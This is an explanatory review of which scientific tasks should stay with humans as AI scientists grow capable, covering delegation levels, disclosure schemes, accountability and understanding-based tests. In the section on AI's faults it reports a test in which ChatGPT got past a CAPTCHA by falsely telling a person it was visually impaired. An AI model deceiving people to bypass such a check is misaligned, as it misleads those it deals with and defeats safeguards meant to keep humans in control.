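# Which Scientific Tasks Should Be Kept from AI, and Who Should Decide

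## What it means to delegate research to AI

Delegating research to AI means having an AI system carry out a research task and relying on the result. Biologists delegate an analysis when they give a chatbot their measurements and put the resulting figures into a paper, but not when they ask it to explain a statistical test and then run the test themselves.

Scientists have delegated work to machines for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s a Stanford program called DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory readings about as well as an expert could, and a robot called Adam later chose, ran and interpreted its own experiments on yeast genes, as King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recounts. Humbler cases go unnoticed. Frechette and Pierce-Lopez, a software founder and a librarian writing on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, point out that anyone who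 trusts the ranking of a Google Scholar search has already left part of the literature search to an algorithm that outsiders cannot inspect. (Frechette sells an AI research tool, and so has some interest in making the next step look small.)

Researchers can now delegate a wider range of tasks to AI. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web search or a programming environment. An AI scientist is a system of such agents built to run a whole research project, from idea to written paper. Because these systems can do most of the steps in some fields, research institutions face a new choice about whether to make some steps reserved tasks, which a rule or norm keeps for humans even where AI could do them.

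### One study, seven phases

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a common soil bacterium helps tomato seedlings survive drought. The group has to settle on that question, choose a method, grow and measure the plants, analyse the measurements, interpret the results, write the paper and get it through peer review.

Publishers already have standard names for most of this work. CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, lists 14 kinds of work that go into a paper, and journals use it to record who did what. In the *CRediT role descriptors* from NISO, the US standards body that maintains the list, "conceptualization" covers forming research goals and "investigation" covers performing experiments. Eleven of the roles fit within the seven phases. The other three (funding acquisition, project administration and supervision) span the whole project.

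CRediT has no role called interpretation and none for refereeing, because "writing – review & editing" covers only comments from inside the research group. Anyone who drafts a rule on AI from the CRediT list will miss both phases.

At each phase, the group can use AI to one of three degrees. At the lowest, AI helps a person do the task. In delegation with human sign-off, AI does the task and a person accepts or rejects the output before anything depends on it. In full automation, the output goes straight into the next step.

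| Phase | CRediT roles | Help | Delegation with sign-off | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Conceptualization | AI summarises earlier work on soil bacteria; the researcher picks the question | AI ranks twenty hypotheses; the researcher approves one | AI picks a hypothesis and starts on the design |
| Method | Methodology | AI checks the researcher's sample size | AI writes the protocol; the researcher corrects and approves it | The protocol goes directly to a laboratory robot |
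| Data | Investigation, data curation, resources | A student measures the plants; software flags odd readings | A robot grows and photographs the plants; the student accepts each batch | The robot decides which plants to discard and which to regrow |
| Analysis | Formal analysis, software, validation, visualization | AI finds a bug in the student's code | AI runs the analysis; the student reruns it before accepting it | The figures go into the draft unchecked |
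| Interpretation | None | AI lists rival explanations for the researcher to weigh | AI argues that the bacterium protects the seedlings; the researcher endorses or rejects that | AI's conclusion becomes the paper's conclusion |
| Writing | Both writing roles | AI corrects the grammar | AI drafts the paper; every author reads and approves it | AI writes and submits the paper |
| Review | None | A referee asks AI about an unfamiliar test | AI drafts the report; the referee checks and signs it | The journal acts on AI's score |

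The sign-off column does not distinguish a student who reruns every line of the code from one who glances at a graph and clicks "approve".

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes a finer scale with five levels, from human-only research to full autonomy, which no current system has reached. It draws a good line between AI that executes and AI that leads, based on whether ordinary progress still depends on a person's routine checks, regardless of how many steps the software completes in sequence. A system's level therefore depends partly on how people use it. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system that researchers can use either as a collaborator or end to end. The collaborative version contributed to a paper accepted by the ALIFE 2026 conference.

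The degree of delegation also varies by task within one project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, grades AI's autonomy in development work from 1 to 5. Running experiments reached level 4, where AI plans and iterates within goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was generally at level 2 and never exceeded level 3. A single rule for "AI in research" would have to treat these two tasks alike.

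### What AI can do in each phase

The best-known AI scientist is The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. According to Sakana AI, which developed it with university partners, a person supplies a broad research direction, and the system generates ideas, searches the literature, writes the code, runs experiments along many branches in parallel, and writes up the result. The team submitted three unedited papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 from human referees, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and ahead of 55% of the human-written papers. The team then withdrew it, as planned. Workshops have a lower standard than the main conference, and none of the three papers met the higher one. Sakana AI also lists naive ideas and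 inaccurate citations among the system's faults.

*ScientistTwo*, a Google project by Nam, Yoon and colleagues from September 2026, tested an AI system on 107 research problems taken from recent papers at top venues. The system beat the best published human result on 86 of them. When the team audited the system's papers, the code reproduced the reported scores and none of the 1,814 references were invented. The papers' high ratings came from AI reviewers, so they are weak evidence of what human referees would think. It also matters that people had already chosen each problem and decided how to measure success.

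The main evidence on the question phase concerns Co-Scientist, an AI system that Gottweis and colleagues presented in *Nature* in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains the procedure. A scientist states a goal. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, another groups them to keep the set varied, and a third criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then compares them in simulated debates and scores them with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Another agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses. The cycle repeats, and the scientist receives a research proposal to review.

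Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts how Gary Peltz of Stanford used the company's Co-Scientist system to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The result shows that the system can pick well, but five drugs in one laboratory, in a story the developer chose to tell, can't show that it generally picks better than experts. Its makers still call it a partner and leave the decisions to users. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system published the same day, intend a scientist always to be in the loop.

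A laboratory can delegate the method of an experiment to AI without delegating the collection of data. 张 (Zhang, 2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a July 2026 test in which researchers asked the system Biomni to plan the insertion of a short piece of DNA into a ring-shaped DNA molecule. Biomni chose the sequence, the assembly method, the steps for growing the bacteria and the check for success, but did none of the physical work. King, the roboticist behind Adam, told the newspaper that such protocols often look complete and then fail, much as a soufflé recipe does in the hands of a novice. Self-driving laboratories do choose and run physical experiments, but each works within a defined domain. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists,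 but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". The tomato group could already delegate its protocol, but delegating the watering would be harder.

AI is further along in analysis. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system finished in minutes biomedical analyses that take people months, working on questions that a scientist had defined. Interpretation is harder to judge, partly because failures there look like ordinary results. Zhang describes a Stanford geneticist who gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos overlooked a column that separated two kinds of DNA region. Once the geneticist corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed, which it would probably have missed without someone who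 knew what the column was for.

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, put the cost of an automatically generated paper as low as $15, and cite one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Sakana AI's automated reviewer predicted real conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69% (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers), about the same as human reviewers. This score measures agreement with past decisions, and is weaker evidence of whether the reviews are good.

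Kong and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, conclude that AI is strong on structured tasks whose results can be checked externally and fragile on novel ideas and scientific judgment. This still looks broadly right, but the range of tasks AI can do well is changing quickly. In mathematics, where software can check a proof, AI systems already solve research problems. Outside such fields, checking results is a weak point. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

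### Why the question has changed

Many of the first rules on AI in research date from 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. They mostly responded to concerns that the tools made things up and that confidential text pasted into them might leak. That year, some funders barred their reviewers from using AI on grant applications. In the 2025 article *Automating the practice of science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues likewise attribute the restrictions on AI peer review to doubts about efficacy, reliability and confidentiality.

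Better tools and arrangements can meet these complaints. A university can run a model on its own computers so that no manuscript leaves the building. Invented references, a known fault of The AI Scientist, did not turn up in the ScientistTwo audit. Reliability is still a good reason for caution in many areas, as the Kosmos case suggests, but only until the tools improve. Anyone who wants to keep a task for humans even when AI can do it well needs to explain what would be lost by delegating it.

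### Can AI do the task, and should it?

Musslick and colleagues distinguish whether automating a given scientific practice is feasible from whether anyone has good reason to want it. People tend to conflate these two questions when they argue about AI in science.

On feasibility they name four obstacles:

- The inputs may be scattered or unreliable. Choosing a research question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements.
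- The computation may be intractable, as when the number of possible experiments grows exponentially.
- The hardware may be too demanding, as with invasive brain recordings.
- The goal may be subjective. Choosing between two scientific models can come down to preference, and a machine needs a stated objective.

Since they submitted the article in March 2024, agents that search and read on their own have considerably reduced the first obstacle on the list, while the third has changed much less.

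Whether automation is desirable depends, in their account, on what science is for. Some of its goals are ethical and social, such as cheap and fast discoveries that improve health. Automation serves these goals well once the need is clear and the question is well defined. But deciding what society needs requires judging changing human circumstances, and they argue that people should stay involved in that decision. Other goals concern knowledge, and here better prediction can mean less understanding. A complex model may predict new stable materials more accurately but leave scientists unable to see how it does so. An engineer may accept that, but the loss is greater in basic science, where understanding is much of the point.

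Whether AI can do a task and whether it should are separate questions, and the answers can differ. Few people would object in principle to a robot that waters tomato seedlings, but the group doesn't have one. AI can already do at least part of the work of choosing which hypothesis to test, and this is where people begin to object in principle. Subjective goals raise both questions, because a goal that nobody can write down is hard to automate and may also be one that people should set for themselves. Technical progress may make such goals easier to automate, but it doesn't settle whether people should set them.

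Musslick and colleagues also discuss the "paradox of automation," in which human overseers become more vital as an automated system becomes more efficient, because they step in rarely but when it matters. They acknowledge that the paradox holds only while the system makes mistakes. It therefore supports keeping a person on watch for now, but gives no reason to keep a task from a system that has stopped making mistakes.

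### Four forms of rule

An institution can regulate a task in four ways. The strictest is prohibition, as when a journal forbids its referees to use AI on a manuscript. The second is to permit AI on certain conditions, for example that the model runs on the university's own machines or that the authors release their logs. Pierce-Lopez's employer, the New England College of Optometry, is taking roughly this approach by building a tool to check AI platforms against its ethical and legal requirements before it adopts them.

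Mandatory human sign-off lets AI do the work but requires a person to approve the result and take responsibility for it. Musslick and colleagues suggest a version for publishing, in which a journal would accept an article from an automated system only if its human authors attached their own critical evaluation.

The lightest form requires only disclosure. *GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)* (Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard declaration for this purpose, since CRediT records only human contributions. Researchers state which tasks they delegated, at what stage, and to which tool and version. The CUNY Graduate Center's *AI Use Disclosure* page turns the scheme into a web form whose first question is who delegated the tasks. In Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT* post, the scheme's designers present it as a tool for clarity, not enforcement, and concede that it cannot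 guarantee verification.

Only a prohibition keeps a whole task for humans. Requiring disclosure keeps no part of it for them, and setting conditions keeps AI out only until someone meets them. Requiring sign-off leaves humans only the decision to accept the work, which is worthwhile only if the person signing can check it. For most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined, an outside referee would not have had the logs needed to check the work.

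## Tests for deciding which tasks stay with humans

Some of the reasons people give for keeping a research task from AI concern its faults and will stop applying as developers fix those faults, while others would hold even if AI made no mistakes. One test for telling them apart is whether the reason would still apply to a system that did the task better than any person could.

Invented references are only a temporary reason to keep a task from AI. In *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*, the Oxford astrophysicist Stevance recounts how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted submissions containing more than 100 made-up citations. The conference's board replied that wrong references in 1.1% of papers did not necessarily invalidate the papers' content, which Stevance calls a "who cares" attitude. The complaint is fair, but the ScientistTwo audit showed that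 AI systems can avoid this fault. A journal that bars AI from literature reviews for this reason alone should therefore expect to lift the ban.

Bias and misconduct by AI belong in the same group. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) describe a test in which ChatGPT got past a CAPTCHA, a check that a website's user is human, by telling a person that it was visually impaired and needed help. An AI agent that cuts corners like this might also fabricate data. They also warn of lost skills and of errors for which nobody can be held responsible, and greater accuracy alone would not remove those worries. Many arguments mix the two kinds of reason, which causes trouble later. If a learned society justifies a rule mostly by AI's mistakes, its members will treat the rule as obsolete once the mistakes become rare.

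| Reason for keeping a task human | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|
| AI makes mistakes or invents references | Tests showing that it makes fewer than people do |
| AI output is biased | Tests showing less bias than in human work |
| AI only recycles old ideas | New ideas from AI that hold up |
| Everyone consults the same few systems | Systems that differ from one another, or that vary their own methods |
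| People must be able to catch AI's failures | Independent proof that AI is reliable and pursues human aims |
| Nobody can answer for an error | People who can check the work, or AI systems that can bear responsibility |
| People would no longer understand the world they act on | Better AI would not be enough; people would have to learn what it found |
| The people affected should choose the aims | Nothing, since predicting their choice is different from letting them choose |

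### Understanding less than one thinks

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, make the best-known argument that better tools may leave scientists understanding less. Messeri is an anthropologist and Crockett a psychologist. They sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An Oracle digests the literature and proposes hypotheses, a Surrogate generates data or stands in for human participants, a Quant analyses datasets too large for people, and an Arbiter judges papers. Scientists who trust AI in these roles, they argue, risk three illusions:

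- The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands a phenomenon more deeply than one does. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may think that the model explains it.
- The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one is exploring all the testable hypotheses, when one is exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it carries those of its developers and training data.

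The evidence is strongest for explanatory depth. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, even though they had been given no explanation. In other experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated what they knew. Most participants were not scientists working in their own fields, and Messeri and Crockett list as an open question whether expertise offers protection. Still, given these results, a researcher's own assurance that they understand an analysis is poor evidence that they do, so someone else has to ask the questions.

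The other two illusions accompany what Messeri and Crockett call monocultures, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop. If AI makes some kinds of research easier, those kinds will crowd out the rest, and if AI replaces people with different backgrounds, science loses their points of view. In the Scientific American interview *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett adds that an error in one widely used model could spread through many fields.

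Messeri and Crockett expect all these risks to outlast AI's technical faults, and think more human-like systems may make them worse. This is plausible for the illusion of explanatory depth, which is a human tendency. It is less certain for monocultures, since a more capable system might vary its assumptions and methods. Neither worry leads directly to a list of tasks to reserve for humans. Messeri and Crockett see little risk in having AI write code that the researcher could have written, and Crockett suggests that funders, editors and universities counter monocultures by supporting varied research.

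### When nobody can answer for an error

Hosseini and colleagues worry about a responsibility gap, in which harm or error occurs and no human can fairly be held responsible. They argue that an AI agent can't be accountable because it is not a moral agent. The researchers who relied on it may not have known its limits, or may have found its result too complicated to check, so they are not fully responsible either. Hosseini and colleagues compare these researchers to drivers who crash a Tesla while using its driving assistance. In science the harm can spread further, because a wrong finding may shape medical practice or farm policy.

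Human researchers make errors too, some of them fatal. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026), which concerns applications to research ethics and safety committees, argues that human errors happen within a framework of norms and responsibilities in which AI has no legal or moral standing. This is a reason to make a named person responsible for the work, even if AI makes fewer errors than people.

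Hosseini and colleagues suggest adding an "AI guarantor" to research teams, who would take responsibility for AI's contributions. A guarantor who can't check the work would only be someone to blame. But a guarantor can check the work without following every internal step. Laboratory heads answer for instruments they could not build, if someone has tested the instrument and the laboratory uses it within the tested range.

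The essay also suggests tasks that scientists might decide not to automate fully. One group is entry-level work that teaches trainees to think critically, such as experiments to identify protein interactions or the analysis of qualitative data. The other is decisions about funding and publication, because of their effects on science and society. As precedents, Hosseini and colleagues cite schools that still teach handwriting and the long-standing view that machines should not decide to kill people. A rule against full automation would still allow an AI system to rank every grant application, as long as a panel made the awards.

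### Who asks the question and who draws the conclusion

Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, published in PNAS Nexus, go further and list tasks that authors may not delegate at all. They want humans to lead the original research question and the "final evidentiary judgment" (the decision about what the evidence shows) in every published paper. They also forbid using AI to judge whether a study is feasible, collect data face to face, analyse bias, assess the quality of data or writing, or recommend policies. AI may search the literature, help design the study, choose methods, write code and analyse data, but authors must disclose generative use. The distinction is between assistance and authorship, regardless of how difficult the task is. Approving the output of a process that machines have largely directed does not count as human control.

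The two lists are hard to apply together. One allows AI to generate hypotheses and find gaps in the literature, while the other bars it from generating ideas or "seeding" research questions. If an AI system reports that nobody has tested whether a certain soil bacterium protects tomato seedlings from drought, it has found a gap but also practically supplied the research question. Likewise, AI is allowed to validate data but not to assess its quality.

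The reasons also differ in how long they will last. Branas and Levine argue that people should ask the questions, if for no other reason, because machines recycle their training data and would lead science to repeat itself. That reason may stop applying, and AI's many new results in mathematics already weaken it, though finding a new answer to an old question is different from asking a new one. Their point about independence is more durable. Science corrects itself because many people pursue different approaches, and in their view a single system that simulates variety does not replace people who really disagree. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) reaches a similar view of authorship through a different argument, that once software handles the routine work, scientists' distinctive remaining role is to form original questions, expose hidden assumptions and take responsibility.

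### The understanding test and the direction test

Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* in October 2026. They try to exclude from the start any reasons for keeping tasks with humans that would expire as AI improves. They assume that AI outperforms people at the main tasks of research, with fewer errors, less bias and greater efficiency. This assumption covers only competence, so AI might still pursue aims that people don't share. Heidari and Mohseni argue that if people should lead research even under these conditions, they should also lead it now.

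Heidari and Mohseni ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. Most people would use its answers, but nobody could say why a vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. Such a world would lack durable collective human understanding, pursued in the service of human ends and values, which Heidari and Mohseni consider an indispensable aim of science. They define this understanding as a grasp of "how and why the world works" that a community of human inquirers shares. It shows in the ability to explain, predict and contest claims about the world. It is distributed across the community's members and lasts because they pass it on to newcomers.

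Understanding in this sense requires that people can explain a claim along with its assumptions and limits, challenge it and if necessary reject it, and keep doing the work without depending wholly on one AI system. Stevance gives an example of such dependence, in which a company raises the price of its AI research assistant, withdraws the version a project relied on, or goes bankrupt, and years of publicly funded work may be lost.

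From this aim they derive two tests:

- The understanding test permits researchers to delegate a task only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and will keep the skills to do so.
- The direction test leaves judgments about which questions matter, and what findings mean for human ends, with accountable humans. Stakeholders (human institutions and the communities that research affects) have authority over its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers, who answer to the scientific community, have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

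A use of AI has to pass both tests. The understanding test applies to the community, so no single author needs to understand everything, and people may use AI to gain their understanding. Heidari and Mohseni also apply the tests to each phase of research, but offer the results as defaults that a field can adapt.

Heidari and Mohseni give three arguments for the tests. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets a community notice and correct failures, including failures of AI. And a society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue. They acknowledge that the second argument would weaken if people could verify that AI was reliable and shared their aims. The other two would not, but they are claims about what is worth having, and someone who values science only for its cures may reject the first. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that money spent explaining results that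 already work can't be spent finding new ones.

Heidari and Mohseni's approach to enforcement fits Messeri and Crockett's evidence well. Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI system for one, so Heidari and Mohseni want to examine researchers in qualifying examinations, job talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers, where people already have to defend their work. For research direction, they say a named person must take responsibility for each question and conclusion, give reasons for endorsing it, and have real authority to reject what AI proposes.

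Heidari and Mohseni disclose that the wording of both tests, and of the definition of understanding, came from suggestions by Anthropic's Claude, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. Heidari had written the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. By the paper's own standard, using Claude's wording is acceptable if Heidari and Mohseni can defend it. Their replies to objections are some evidence that they can, although Claude helped draft those too.

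### Scientists already trust experts they cannot check

The understanding test may seem stricter than the standard scientists apply to each other. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent roughly 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events involving short-lived particles. None of the authors could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced.

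Hardwig concluded that it can be rational to believe something because one has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe it. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But trusting an expert in this way is rational only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI undermines the trust that science depends on. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientific collaboration requires trust between agents who can be held accountable, and that essentially opaque AI creates a problem for this view. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, responds using the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 without trusting it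 as they would a colleague, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly run experiments showing that it is reliable for the purpose.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that a human expert can be questioned and contested, whereas an AI output that no human understands leaves a gap in the community's understanding. They say reliability may be enough for knowledge, but understanding is a separate aim. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, even though AlphaFold does not reveal the principles behind its success.

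Ortmann has the stronger argument about when scientists may use a result. With AlphaFold2, the chain does end with people who have evidence, though their evidence is about the system's record rather than the particular protein. The fact that nobody can see inside a well-tested tool isn't enough to justify a rule against it. Heidari and Mohseni would also let scientists use such a result, labeled as verified but not yet understood. Ortmann's condition requires that some people keep the skill to run the tests.

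### AI could count as a member of the community

If understanding can be divided among 99 physicists, an AI system might hold part of it. Heidari and Mohseni respond that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. If an AI system understood the climate and no person did, people could act on its advice but not contest it.

Part of this reply is true by definition, because the aim was already defined as *human* understanding. The stronger part is the practical point that people who act on a finding need to be able to tell when it is no longer true, which they can't do if only an AI system understands it.

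Heidari and Mohseni's position on accountability is more open. Current AI systems do not answer to professional norms, have no reputation to lose, and can't be punished as members of a profession can. But communities decide who counts as a member and who can bear responsibility, and they have changed their minds about both before. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny them that standing. The wider community would then have to decide how to share the direction of research with them. So accountability remains a reason to reserve tasks for humans, however accurate AI systems become, unless institutions change the standing of those systems.

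### A perfect AI would know what people want

Scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. An AI system that knew everyone's values might choose better. Heidari and Mohseni accept that those people have little input, and they welcome AI that gathers preferences and proposes research agendas. But they object to letting AI make the choice, because people partly form their values by deliberating. Even if an AI system could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

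Hosseini argues in a Newsday opinion piece that it is unclear what the AI system would be aligned with, because people do not agree on a single set of values. Even knowing exactly what people disagree about would not resolve the disagreement.

The election analogy supports keeping some decisions with humans more than others. It works for a national funding agency deciding between research on dementia and research on malaria, because handing that decision to AI could bypass the public's choice. It gives little reason to stop the head of a small laboratory from letting AI choose which soil bacterium to study, because nobody voted on that before AI either. There, the case for a human choice depends more on having someone who answers for it. Heidari and Mohseni come close to this view. Because full deliberation is demanding, they would keep it for research priorities and the meaning of major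 findings, and let people delegate many routine choices as long as people set the standards and can reject the proposals.

### Science has always lost skills

Few researchers still do by hand the calculations that their statistical software does, and Hosseini and colleagues agree that scientists no longer need to know how to use a slide rule. An argument for preserving the skills that AI displaces therefore has to explain why they are different.

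Heidari and Mohseni point out that when earlier researchers gave up a task, the understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers. AI can take over a task and leave no one who understands it. Older tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would expose its errors.

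The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Appel and Haken proved it by using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Mathematicians argued about whether this was a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

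This reply lets a rule-maker check who still has the skill. If a field automates its statistics but keeps enough statisticians, it has lost little. Not every researcher needs to keep every skill. The evidence that AI weakens skills comes mostly from learners, so a rule that trainees must do a task without AI is easier to defend than the same rule for everybody.

### From reasons to a procedure

A laboratory, journal or funder can turn these arguments into a series of steps:

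1. Write down the reason for reserving the task, and strike out whatever a flawless AI system would make irrelevant. If nothing remains, set a temporary condition with a review date instead of reserving the task.
2. Break the task into parts. Heidari and Mohseni note that the line between human and AI work runs within each phase of research.
3. For each part, ask where the understanding comes from. Name the people who could explain the result, challenge it and redo the work if the AI system disappeared.
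4. Ask whether the part involves deciding which questions matter or what a finding means for people. If so, name who decides, and check that they have the time and authority to say no.
5. Choose the lightest rule that protects what the earlier steps identified, and make sure that someone can observe whether people follow it. If nobody can observe the process, test the people instead.

Screening abstracts for a systematic review (a study that gathers all the research on one question) is an easy case. Bahji, a psychiatrist and deputy editor of a journal, writes in *In the room but not on the byline* (2026) that using AI tools to screen thousands of abstracts did not feel unethical. Hosseini and colleagues cite a claim by the developers of otto-SR, an AI agent for systematic reviews, that it did the equivalent of twelve work-years of reviewing in two days.

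The main worry about using AI for systematic reviews is that it will miss relevant studies. That reason for keeping the task with humans will stop applying as AI improves, and a team can measure the problem by having people screen a random sample. On the understanding test, Heidari and Mohseni hold that in a well-structured literature the understanding comes mainly from synthesis, so AI may retrieve and screen studies. Under the direction test, people should set the inclusion criteria, because choosing to leave out studies of side effects, for example, is a decision about what matters. Hosseini and colleagues caution that handing systematic reviews to AI may have unforeseen effects on how researchers learn. A department could address this by having students screen the studies for one review by hand.

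Suppose a trial of a blood-thinning drug finds that, for every 1,000 patients, it prevents ten strokes and causes fifteen serious bleeds. AI may calculate both figures and their uncertainty, as long as the researchers understand the method. But if an AI system also explains what the result means and the researchers simply adopt its explanation, they are relying on the system's word instead of their own understanding, and the delegation fails the understanding test. Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to interpret the result themselves first, because seeing the AI system's interpretation can anchor them even when it is right.

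Data analysis cannot establish how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. Patients, doctors and regulators all have a stake in that judgment, so under the direction test it stays with humans, and the trial's investigators should not make it alone. Branas and Levine reach the same result by reserving final conclusions and policy recommendations for humans. AI could still list rival interpretations, or point out that the bleeding occurred mostly in patients over 80.

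### Where the tests give no clear answer

The proposals differ on whether a scientist may adopt, for good reasons, a research question that AI suggested. Heidari and Mohseni would accept this, because a named person endorses the question and could have refused. Branas and Levine would reject it, because the question did not originate with a human. Heidari and Mohseni's standard is easier for an editor to apply, since authors can be asked to defend a question but can hardly prove that they thought of it. On validation, Branas and Levine keep quality assessment of data for people, while Heidari and Mohseni let AI do much of the checking, arguing that confirming a result does not by itself produce understanding.

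Neither of Heidari and Mohseni's tests specifies how many people must understand something. A result that only three specialists in the world can explain and contest might count as understood by the community, but that understanding would be precarious. Heidari and Mohseni judge a practice by whether it moves a community towards these abilities or away from them. They leave each field to decide how much dependence on AI it will accept, so two fields could apply the same test and adopt opposite rules.

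Some tasks are hard to classify because researchers disagree about where the understanding comes from. Heidari and Mohseni argue that in ethnography, the relationship between researcher and participants is the method, so replacing the researcher changes the study. Sorting interview transcripts into themes is harder to classify. One team may regard it as clerical work, while another believes that reading every transcript is how it comes to understand the people it interviewed. Hosseini and colleagues give qualitative analysis as an example of work to protect because it trains students, but that reason would not stop an experienced researcher from delegating it.

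Value judgments hidden in technical work cause a similar problem. A strict threshold for screening abstracts saves labour but may exclude the only study that reports a rare harm. Heidari and Mohseni say that researchers and stakeholders sometimes have to make such choices together, but research involves too many of them for a committee to consider each one. The advice to reserve deliberation for sufficiently important decisions is sensible, but it doesn't settle who decides which ones are important.

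In an emergency where delegating both the experiments and their interpretation to AI would save many lives, Heidari and Mohseni would allow a suspension of the understanding test but not the direction test. They set four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, stakeholders or their legitimate representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose the suspension, and explaining the results later gets priority. Democratic decisions take time, so a funder that wanted to use this exception in an epidemic would need to agree on the process beforehand.

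## What delegation gains and what reservation costs

Keeping a task for humans means giving up whatever AI would have added by doing it. Anyone who makes this a rule needs to know how large that gain would be and who would receive it. Most available estimates count papers, which are easy to count but a poor measure of discoveries.

### Researchers who use AI publish more

The largest count of papers that used AI comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained a language model to identify these papers by title and abstract, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75%, and agreed well with experts' hand labels on a sample.

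Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead a team after 7.33 years instead of 8.70. Teams that used AI averaged 1.33 fewer people, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists.

Researchers can't predict from these figures what would happen if they took up AI, because people with good data and generous funding may both use AI more and publish more. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it. Most of the AI they counted also consists of older methods, such as the pattern recognition of the 2000s and 2010s, and they call their results for the period since 2023 preliminary.

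Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked at chatbots specifically in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024, using a detector for wording typical of GPT-3.5. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the point of adopting AI, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted it. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The largest rise, 89.3%, was among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that AI saves the most work for people writing in a second language.

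*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) demonstrates that the method would show a rise in output even if AI had no effect. Suppose a useless detector flags 20% of papers at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 20% chance of being flagged, while an author who posts three has a 49% chance of at least one flag. The month of an author's first flagged paper, which the method treats as the month of adoption, therefore tends to be a busy one. The months before it contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be quiet, and output appears to jump at adoption even though nothing has changed.

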